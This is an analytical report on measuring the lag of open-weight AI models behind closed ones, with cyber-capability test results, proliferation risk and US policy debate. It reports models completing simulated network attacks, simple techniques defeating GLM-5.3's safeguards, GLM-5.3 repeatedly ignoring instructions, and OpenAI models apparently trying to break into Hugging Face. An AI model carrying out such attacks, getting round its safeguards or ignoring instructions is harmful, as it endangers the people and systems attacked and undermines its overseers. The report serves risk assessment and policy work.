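The logarithm gives the number of doublings between the two groups. A ratio of 2 is one doubling, or 5.5 months, and a ratio of 4 is two doublings, or 11 months. The result is close to Epoch AI's figure of four months, but it depends on the assumed doubling time. If the horizon of closed models doubled every four months, the same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months. Faster progress at the frontier shortens the lag for the same difference in capability, so the ratio is worth reporting too.

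Mozilla also estimates that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed ones. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. This forecast, like Dborin's line, deserves caution, particularly since Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. METR says it may measure a model long after its release or skip it. Skipping a strong open model would make the lag look longer than it is, and skipping a strong closed one would make it look shorter.

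Mozilla concludes that either open or closed models will do for tasks under eight hours and that neither will for tasks over twelve. This treats the horizon as a sharp cutoff, but a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails about half of all 12-hour tasks and completes some longer ones. A longer horizon helps with tasks of many lengths, including short ones where a company needs a model to succeed almost every time.

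### What to report

An estimate of the lag should include the index and its version, the date of the calculation, the open-weight model, and the closed model that first matched the open model's score. Readers can then check the result and see whether it depends on a score difference of a fraction of a point. The lag should end on the day the weights became public. Measuring from the previous closed record-holder as well gives a range, such as 153 to 195 days for Kimi K2.6.

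Reports should give the lag at release, the lag today and the score gap together. Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, for example, could be written as: "On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model. It was 64 days behind publicly available closed models when its weights were released and is 93 days behind now. The best closed model is 31 points ahead."

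A general index should come with a result from private benchmarks, even an older or rougher one, because open models seem to do better on public tests than on private ones. They also seem to do better in coding than in many other skills, so if the reader cares about a particular skill, the lag in that skill should come first.

The report should also say that the figure leaves out unreleased models, and give an idea of how much that could matter. Mythos may have finished training 114 days before Fable 5 was released, a longer gap than Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on 3 December.

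## Which measures bear on proliferation risk

Someone who wants to misuse an AI model needs only one that is good enough for the job. Developers cannot recall weights they have published, so that model stays within reach whatever happens in the rest of the field. The quantity that bears most directly on proliferation is therefore a maximum over open-weight models:

M(t) = the highest score on a dangerous skill among all open-weight models published by date t

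M cannot fall, because people keep their copies whatever the developer does next. It can rise without a new release if someone fine-tunes an old model or finds a better way to use it. A score from release day is therefore a minimum estimate of what the weights will eventually allow.

The danger can fall even though M cannot, because defenders can repair the software a model can attack. A skill that alarms people one year may achieve little a few years later. M measures only the capability that anyone can obtain, so forecasting harm also requires evidence about attackers and defences.

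### How each measure responds to a dangerous release

Suppose a field has 1,000 models, of which 600 have open weights. The open models handle 70 trillion of the 100 trillion tokens customers use each month and account for 10% of the 10²⁷ FLOP used to train them all. Five models, all closed, score above 150 on a test of a dangerous skill. The best open-weight model scores 140.

The table covers three events in this invented field. In the first, developers release 1,000 open-weight models that score 110, cost almost nothing to make and attract almost no users. In the second, one developer instead releases an open-weight model that scores 155, takes 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and handles 0.1 trillion tokens a month. In the last column, ten closed models scoring above 150 follow that release. They take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and draw 10 trillion tokens a month away from open models.

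| Measure | At the start | After 1,000 weak open models | After one strong open model | After one strong open model and ten strong closed ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open share by count | 60% | 80% | 60% | 59% |
| Open share of models above 150 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 6% |
| Open share of tokens | 70% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Open share of training compute | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Highest open-weight score (M) | 140 | 140 | 155 | 155 |

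The thousand weak models raise the open share of the raw count by 20 percentage points and leave M unchanged. The strong model raises M by 15 points and changes the raw-count share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Of the four shares, only the share of models above 150 responds clearly to the strong release. That share falls from 17% to 6% when closed developers release more models, although anyone can still download the strong one. Every open share has this fault, because closed models increase its denominator but take nothing away from people who already have open weights.

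Real releases show the same weakness in measures of use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, found that in the month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as OpenAI's gpt-oss had at the same age. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on CVE-Bench, a test of cyber skills, by 50.5 to 42.2. An average weighted by downloads would have given the stronger model little weight. On another cyber benchmark, Cybench, gpt-oss led by 49.5 to 40.0, so which model sets the maximum can depend on the test.

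Training compute is also a poor guide, because a developer can teach a model a dangerous skill in the last stages of training, and the total number of operations does not show what the training was for. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 24% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3 two months later. Different testers produced the two scores, but the increase is so large that much of it probably came from the special training.

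The general lag is a better guide to proliferation risk than any of the shares, because both the lag and the risk depend on the best models. But it measures overall ability rather than the specific skills that create the risk. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, but similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. A government that relied on the general figure would have expected two more months of warning than it had.

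Kimi K3 showed the opposite pattern. Raschka put it only 95 days behind the closed frontier on a general index, but it did far worse at cyberattacks than the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic blocks advanced offensive requests to Claude, so a model that learned from Claude's answers would pick up general skills but miss most hacking skills. This is a guess about training that Moonshot AI has not documented, but it shows how general and dangerous skills could spread at different speeds.

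### The lag in cyber skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made the most detailed public measurements of a dangerous skill in open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put their lag behind the frontier in cyber skills at 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

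AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen were suited to a person with some technical background, 25 to an apprentice in the field, 19 to a practitioner and 8 to an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

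The other test used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with deliberate weaknesses. On the range for which AISI gave details, a model has to complete 32 steps in order, across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is a little under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. The lag of 4 to 7 months therefore describes the best open-weight model, and V4-Pro was further behind than that on the cyber ranges.

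AISI trusts the ranges less because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses its way in a long task. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on one does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and it thinks its results slightly understate what they can do.

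The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. An attempt of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures are calculated from developers' advertised prices, and V4-Pro completed fewer steps. A fairer comparison uses only the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

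#### Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 and well below the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
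| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It gives credit for partial progress, and the highest level is an attack that lets an outsider run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that level, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Average progress can also understate the risk of misuse. Kimi K3 usually stopped about halfway through the simulated network, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten attempts and 88% for twenty. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, and in a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders. A test report should still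 state how often a model succeeded as well as how far it got on average.

#### GLM-5.3

The next large step came within weeks, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls and gave selected security partners access first. In September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own tests and found GLM-5.3 close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April.

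*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. This suggests that GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold that the previous generation had not reached.

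Other testers found a larger gap. Irregular, a security research firm, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but still trailed it at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

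Epoch AI combines many such tests in the cyber version of its capability index. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart give the underlying scores as 157 for GPT-5.4 (March 2026), 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Mythos Preview (April). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171, which is 11 points above GLM-5.3. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

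Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months looks longer than AISI's estimate, probably mostly because it covers the time from March or April to October, when Epoch AI published it. If Z.ai kept to its schedule and published the weights in late August, the lag at release was four to six months, well within AISI's range.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In December AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI had published in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with better security than the earlier ones. Mythos 5 came out in June and represented the closed frontier at the time.

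*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports how well the two models attacked test networks, called ranges. The first range was a small company network with antivirus software and other standard protections, and the attacker started inside it. Kimi completed all 23 steps in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in two of ten. On the second range, the attacker started outside with no passwords. Kimi succeeded in one of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. The hardest range had no planted weaknesses, and neither model broke into it in twelve attempts each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded there in every run they completed.

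Kimi's one extra success on each of the first two ranges does not show that it is better, because there were so few attempts. The ranges also lacked human defenders and did not cover cloud services. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison but ran Kimi as Moonshot offered it, and Kimi refused none of the tasks.

Before releasing the weights, Moonshot measured this model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). AISI's ranges did not test the writing of new attacks, so the reduction may have worked as intended and still left the model able to find its way through a company's network. One overall "cyber" score would blur the distinction between these two skills.

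The table's last column gives the lag at the open-weight model's release, except for Epoch AI's figure, which is measured back from October.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
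| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Anthropic, building attacks | Claude Mythos Preview | About 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI, cyber index | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | AISI, new simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | 4½ months |

AISI counts Kimi K3.1 Pro from its October launch as a service. Counting to 4 November, when people could download it, adds eleven days.

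AISI concludes that the lag between closed and open models has broadly held while openly available models have become more capable. In spring 2026, closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI has ever recorded, and because the lag held steady, those capabilities were openly available by the autumn. A chart of the lag alone would have shown little change that year, even though M, the highest open-weight score, rose steeply.

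### The missing measure for biology

All these results concern attacks on computers, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other capabilities. None of Epoch AI's domain indexes covers biology. There seems to be no comparable public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in skills that could help someone make a biological weapon.

Biological skills are harder to test than hacking skills. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a program works, and researchers can run the whole test on isolated machines. But a model's correct answers to biology questions do not show that a person with its help could carry out the laboratory work. Some evaluators may also prefer to keep the results of biological tests private.

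Neither the general lag nor the cyber lag is a safe substitute for a biological lag. GLM-5.2 was two months further behind the frontier in general ability than on cyber tasks, while Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking than in general ability. A biological lag could differ from the general one by as much, in either direction.

### Preparation time for defenders

During the lag before open models match the best closed models in a dangerous skill, defenders can use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses in computer systems. Anthropic based its release of Mythos Preview on this idea. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

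Defenders cannot use the whole lag, because a repair protects people only after they install it:

usable preparation time = lag − time needed to find, repair and update

If the lag is five months and a hospital takes seven months to update its equipment, the hospital is exposed for two months even if the manufacturer did everything right. Fixes can also help attackers, because open-source developers often publish a fix in their code some time before the updated program reaches users, and anyone can study it to learn what was wrong. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the updates shipped. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

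#### Restricted and public closed models

A lag behind a model such as Mythos Preview, which only selected defenders can use, means something different from a lag behind a model that anyone can pay to use. Attackers do not have the restricted model unless someone steals it, so defenders have a head start. When an open-weight release ends that head start, attackers gain a great deal, because they go from no access to unmonitored access.

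A public closed model gives attackers some access from the start. They have to work around its safeguards, and the company can detect them and close their accounts, but some will get useful help. Open models' lag behind a public closed model therefore measures the time until misuse becomes unmonitored, which may be well after misuse begins. A public release also gives more help to defenders outside restricted programs, such as a small software company not invited to Project Glasswing, because they can use the frontier model too.

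A restricted head start can be short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks later. According to Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities*, some sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. On that evidence, selected defenders had a frontier model to themselves for about two weeks. The public then had a similar model, behind safeguards, for about four months before Z.ai's planned release of the GLM-5.3 weights. Calling the whole period a five-month head start would hide when the public gained access.

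### What a release adds

The main objection to using M is that a high score on a dangerous skill does not by itself make a release harmful. On this view, the right test is marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, took this approach in its 2024 report on open-weight models. It recommended that the government gather evidence and monitor the risks instead of immediately restricting releases.

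The objection is partly right. If a new open-weight model scores 140 and people could already download one that scored 145, the release adds little, and M correctly stays at 145. People disagree about what else the baseline should include. If it includes closed models, an open-weight release almost never adds a new capability, because a closed model usually had it months earlier. But if the closed model refused to help attackers, or was never available to them, the release can give them a capability they couldn't use before, which a comparison of the two models' abilities would miss.

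How much it changed depends on how well closed models' safeguards work. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress this difference. The government testers, who are more neutral on open-weight models, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. These results don't show that closed models' safeguards would stop a patient and skilled attacker.

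Regulators can also miss a large total increase if they judge each release only against the one before. In the invented field, a single release raised M from 140 to 155. Five releases that each added 3 points would also raise it to 155, but each might seem minor. Bengio and colleagues made this point about small increases in risk. This is a reason to prefer a fixed baseline, such as the open-weight models available on a particular date, over one that moves up with every release.

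#### Evidence of harm so far

A few weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who tracks open models, argued that little had changed in public and that the world would have been more or less fine even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more incidents as existing trends accelerated, but no sudden break. He is right to test predictions of unprecedented damage against events.

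A wave of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but wrote that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly overhaul of how companies maintain software. He also explained that a working attack does not by itself cause harm. To use the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, a criminal would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

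Two months of public evidence can't settle the question, because successful attackers may go unnoticed for a long time and victims seldom learn which tools the attackers used. The wave of disclosures is also ambiguous, since defenders who find and report flaws add to the count just as attackers do. The evidence does weigh against the prediction of immediate disaster, but it is much less informative about the slower damage that Lambert himself expects.

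#### Gains for defenders

Defenders can download the same weights, and a hospital or bank can use them to search its own code for flaws in private. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to break into it in July 2026.

A rise in M therefore strengthens both attackers and defenders, and the balance depends on which side uses the new skill sooner. Large technology companies can search for flaws and repair them within days, but a small town's water utility may have no one to do either. Attackers need to find only one weakness, but they have to avoid detection, and defenders know their own systems better. The benchmarks show only when a skill becomes available to both sides, so estimating the balance takes separate evidence, such as how long organisations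 take to install repairs.

#### The cost of running a model

Some people who can download a model cannot run it. The weights of the largest open-weight models fill several servers, as the figures for Kimi K3 show, and M for models that fit on a home computer is much lower than M for all open-weight models. A useful report would give both values, because a criminal group with money can run larger models than a lone amateur can.

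Rented hardware and hosting companies weaken this limit. Faisal reports that each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's tests cost about $42, not counting failed runs. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, an attacker would spend about $140 per success at a success rate of three in ten, and $420 at one in ten. These amounts would not stop an organised group from attacking one target, but they would add up for anyone attacking thousands.

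Hosting also restores some control over open-weight models, because a hosting company could monitor its users' requests or close their accounts. Only people who run the weights on machines they control escape such oversight entirely. Cost therefore does not prevent dangerous people from using open-weight models, but it does push poorer attackers towards services that can monitor them.

### Where use does matter

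Shares of use are a poor measure of proliferation, since one user may be enough to cause great harm, but they are a good measure of risks that grow with every additional user. For example, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censors its answers in Chinese, about as much as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The model is relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The effect on public opinion depends on how many people ask it questions in Chinese, so CAISI was right to report the model's low download numbers alongside its scores.

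The same applies to unintended faults. In tests separate from its simulated attacks, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne. A model with that fault can do much more damage if thousands of companies let it manage their files than if only a dozen do. A hidden weakness in a popular model would also expose every product built on it at once. For these risks, token counts and surveys of companies that have put a model into production are more informative than M.

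Use also affects how much defenders gain. If a strong open-weight model is available but few security teams have adopted it, attackers benefit first. An official tracking a dangerous skill could therefore pair M with the share of hospitals, utilities or software companies that use a model of similar strength to test their own systems. No public source seems to collect that figure.

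## Choosing and reporting a measure for policymakers

Officials usually ask whether a market is competitive or whether the country relies too much on a foreign supplier. They seldom ask for a specific measure, such as an open share or a lag, so someone else has to pick one. The table lists five common questions, each with an appropriate measure and one that people often use by mistake.

| Policy question | Measure that answers it | Measure often misused for it | Why the misuse misleads |
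|---|---|---|---|
| Do customers have real alternatives? | Each supplier's share of tokens and spending, by developer and by host | A count of models | Models that nobody uses put no pressure on prices, and one company can publish hundreds |
| Does the country depend on Chinese models? | The share of products that run on them, by the developer's and the host's country, with the cost of switching | Rankings on a routing service | Routers carry a small part of AI traffic, and their customers can switch more easily than most |
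| Can researchers study strong models? | The best capability score at each level of access, from API to fully open | The number of models labelled "open source" | Few prominent ones come with the training data that some research needs |
| Could someone misuse a model? | The highest score on the dangerous skill among downloadable models | The general lag | Dangerous skills can spread faster or slower than general ability |
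| Who could build the next frontier model? | The AI chips each developer controls and its total R&D compute | The score gap | A developer can get close to the leaders by copying methods that others paid to find |

Dependence is the hardest of these to measure. No public source seems to give the share of American products that run on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, found that such models are already widespread in the American economy but that "much of that use is hard to track". A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products without disclosing its origin. Dependence also varies with how hard it is to switch. A firm that reaches Chinese models through a router might replace them in an afternoon, but the committees warn that replacing copies embedded in other products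 can take months.

Stocks of chips help show who could build the next frontier model, but not who will gain most from AI. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that open models reduce the computing power needed to put AI to work. Chinese manufacturers could therefore build up valuable industrial data even if export controls held back Chinese training runs.

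### The American debate after Kimi K3

US lawmakers and officials were already uneasy about Chinese models when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Two House committees had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese models since April. In June the Pentagon barred Alibaba from defence contracts, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). A week before the launch, Cooper (2026) of Engadget relayed a CNBC report that the government wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI.

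K3 made the question more urgent because it was strong and downloadable. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) called K3 the largest open-weight model so far. By then, Axios had reported that parts of the administration were reviving earlier plans to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises that report, and 华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026) gives a more detailed account in Chinese. The table lists those plans with later proposals and decisions.

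| Option | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Put more Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist | Commerce studied the idea in 2025 but had added none over distillation by mid-October |
| Use supply-chain security powers against Chinese open models | Commerce circulated a draft rule in summer 2025, and officials who feared stifling innovation stopped it |
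| Make companies that use Chinese models guarantee security and accept liability for data leaks | The White House considered an order but does not appear to have issued one |
| Warn companies about security risks | Three agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, issued a joint advisory in September |
| Sanction developers for distilling American models | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility in July, but no sanctions had followed by mid-November |
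| Restrict remote access to advanced American chips | The administration issued new rules in November |
| Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Officials were discussing it in November |
| Bar Chinese models from federal contract work | The House committees recommended it in November, but their report does not bind anyone |

Zhou (2026) gives the main account of the period up to mid-October in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) covers the chip rules. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reprints a Reuters report on the disclosure plan, and Smalley (2026) lists the committees' main recommendations in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. As far as public reports show, most American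 companies could still download Chinese models and build products on them at the start of December.

#### Dependence

The House committees compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congressional investigators warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees see early signs of the same pattern in AI, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

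The comparison is only partly right, because a phone company needs its supplier for spare parts and repairs, while a company that has downloaded a model's weights risks losing only the next version. Critics of a ban also fear that it would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). The committees accept part of this case. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes one aim of the investigation as finding out whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The committees concluded that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative and recommended a national effort to build one.

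#### Cyberattacks

The committees base their security argument largely on GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (which they call by its older name, Zhipu). They say anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They also cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

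A ban on American companies using the models would not have prevented that attack. ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary against a crackdown, points out that everyone else could still obtain them. Such a ban would leave M, the highest open-weight score on a dangerous skill, unchanged. It would also take useful tools from American defenders, such as the GLM model that Hugging Face used during its July break-in. Even the Entity List has limited effect, because Zhipu is on it and people can still download GLM-5.3. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The cyber argument therefore supports limiting the chips that train future models, or repairing software faster, much better than it supports limiting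 which models American companies may run.

#### Distillation

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. Stan (2026) reported in The Next Web that Kratsios distinguished legitimate distillation from covert theft, and that Nvidia's chief executive wanted America to embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it. Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

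If the accusation is correct, the lag depends partly on policy. Open models catch up sooner when their developers can learn from closed ones, so better protection of closed models could lengthen the lag. Zhou reports that Anthropic added safeguards against distillation in October. Their effect would show up only in later open-weight releases.

Commercial interests affect the whole debate. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and closed developers lose customers to those models. One of Axios' sources said that a leading AI laboratory or one of its allies proposes a ban on open models every three to five months.

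### Figures cited in the debate

Reuters illustrated the spread of Chinese models with OpenRouter's October ranking, in which Chinese models took the top three places by tokens. The ranking is good evidence that these models are popular with developers who use a router, but weak evidence about which models American companies use, because it does not separate American customers from others and most corporate AI use does not go through OpenRouter.

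Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". That may well be true, but "overwhelmingly" could refer to tokens, spending or the number of systems, and the U.S. share can differ greatly between these measures.

The disclosure plan would produce better data on dependence, but it could easily end up as a raw count of companies. A firm that sends one request in a thousand to Qwen would appear on the same list as one that runs its whole business on Qwen. Officials would also have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Anysphere, the American maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A rule that covered only original models would miss Composer 2, while one that covered every derivative would require companies to know which models the software they buy is built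 on.

The figures for the lag were just as easy to misread. In April, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute cited an Epoch AI estimate to Congress that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gave a figure from Mozilla. The two figures measure different gaps, so they can't show that China nearly halved its lag in five months. The seven months compare two countries over several years, while the four months probably come from Mozilla's comparison of how long a task open and closed models can handle.

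The House committees argue that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They cite Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back five months earlier. Five months is only slightly less than six, so the finding does not show that the lag has collapsed. It does support the committees' concern about safety, because the skills that become public after five months are now far more dangerous. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but the government's own testers also rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time.

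ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reported that Donald Trump claimed in September that the United States was ahead of China in AI development. His claim fits the capability rankings, which closed American models led. It is also consistent with CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026), which reported that many companies prefer Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones.

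The White House also used openness as a category. In August it showed AI companies a framework under which developers would voluntarily submit some models for government testing before release. According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, it covered only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Leaving out American open-weight models made some sense while the strongest American models were closed. But testing an open-weight model is useful mainly before its weights are public, whereas a government can ask the developer of a closed model to fix a fault after release. People familiar with the framework said open-weight models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

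### Three briefings from the same evidence

An official who asked how open AI was in September 2026 could have received any of these three accurate answers.

#### A briefing that stresses use

In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, had open weights. Chinese developers made seven of those eight. On a similar service from Vercel, open-weight models handled 56% of the text and accounted for 14% of spending. Both services carry a small part of AI traffic, and their customers can switch models unusually easily. The figures are therefore good evidence that developers who shop around often choose open models, but they don't measure how much American business relies on those models.

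#### A briefing that stresses the frontier

> On 1 September, the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis capability index were closed. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. Estimates from this year put open-weight models about four to six months behind closed models in general ability and four to seven months behind in cyberattack skills. The lag in general ability may be longer, because developers can tune models to public tests and closed developers keep some models private. These figures do not measure how widely people use either kind of model.

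#### A briefing that reports both

The most capable AI models are closed and American, but developers who use routing services send much of their text to cheaper open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Open-weight models are roughly four to six months behind in general ability, which matters less than price for much everyday work. The use figures are a reason to investigate dependence on Chinese suppliers, but they do not measure it, because they leave out most corporate use. The important fact for misuse is that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai planned to publish in late August, performs close to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April. Restricting the use of GLM-5.3 in America would not remove copies elsewhere. There is no comparable public estimate for biological skills.

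An official who saw only the first answer might worry about dependence and overlook the American lead. One who saw only the second might assume that American companies were using the leading models. The combined answer is longer, but it ties each figure to a decision. The briefing on the frontier was out of date by the end of October, when Artificial Analysis changed its tests.

### When a figure becomes a target

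A measure can become misleading once people are rewarded for improving their score on it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Suppose a country's developers have published 100 of the world's 1,000 open-weight models, and its government promises to raise that share from 10% to 25%. The developers can reach the target without training a new model from scratch, by publishing 200 compressed or lightly fine-tuned copies of one existing model, which would give them 300 of 1,200 models.

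Other measures can be manipulated in similar ways. Automated requests can raise download counts, and a free trial can raise a model's share of tokens. Developers can shorten the measured lag by training for public benchmarks. The House committees report that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Download totals are an obvious way to show progress towards such a goal, which gives developers a motive to inflate them, though this is not evidence that they have.

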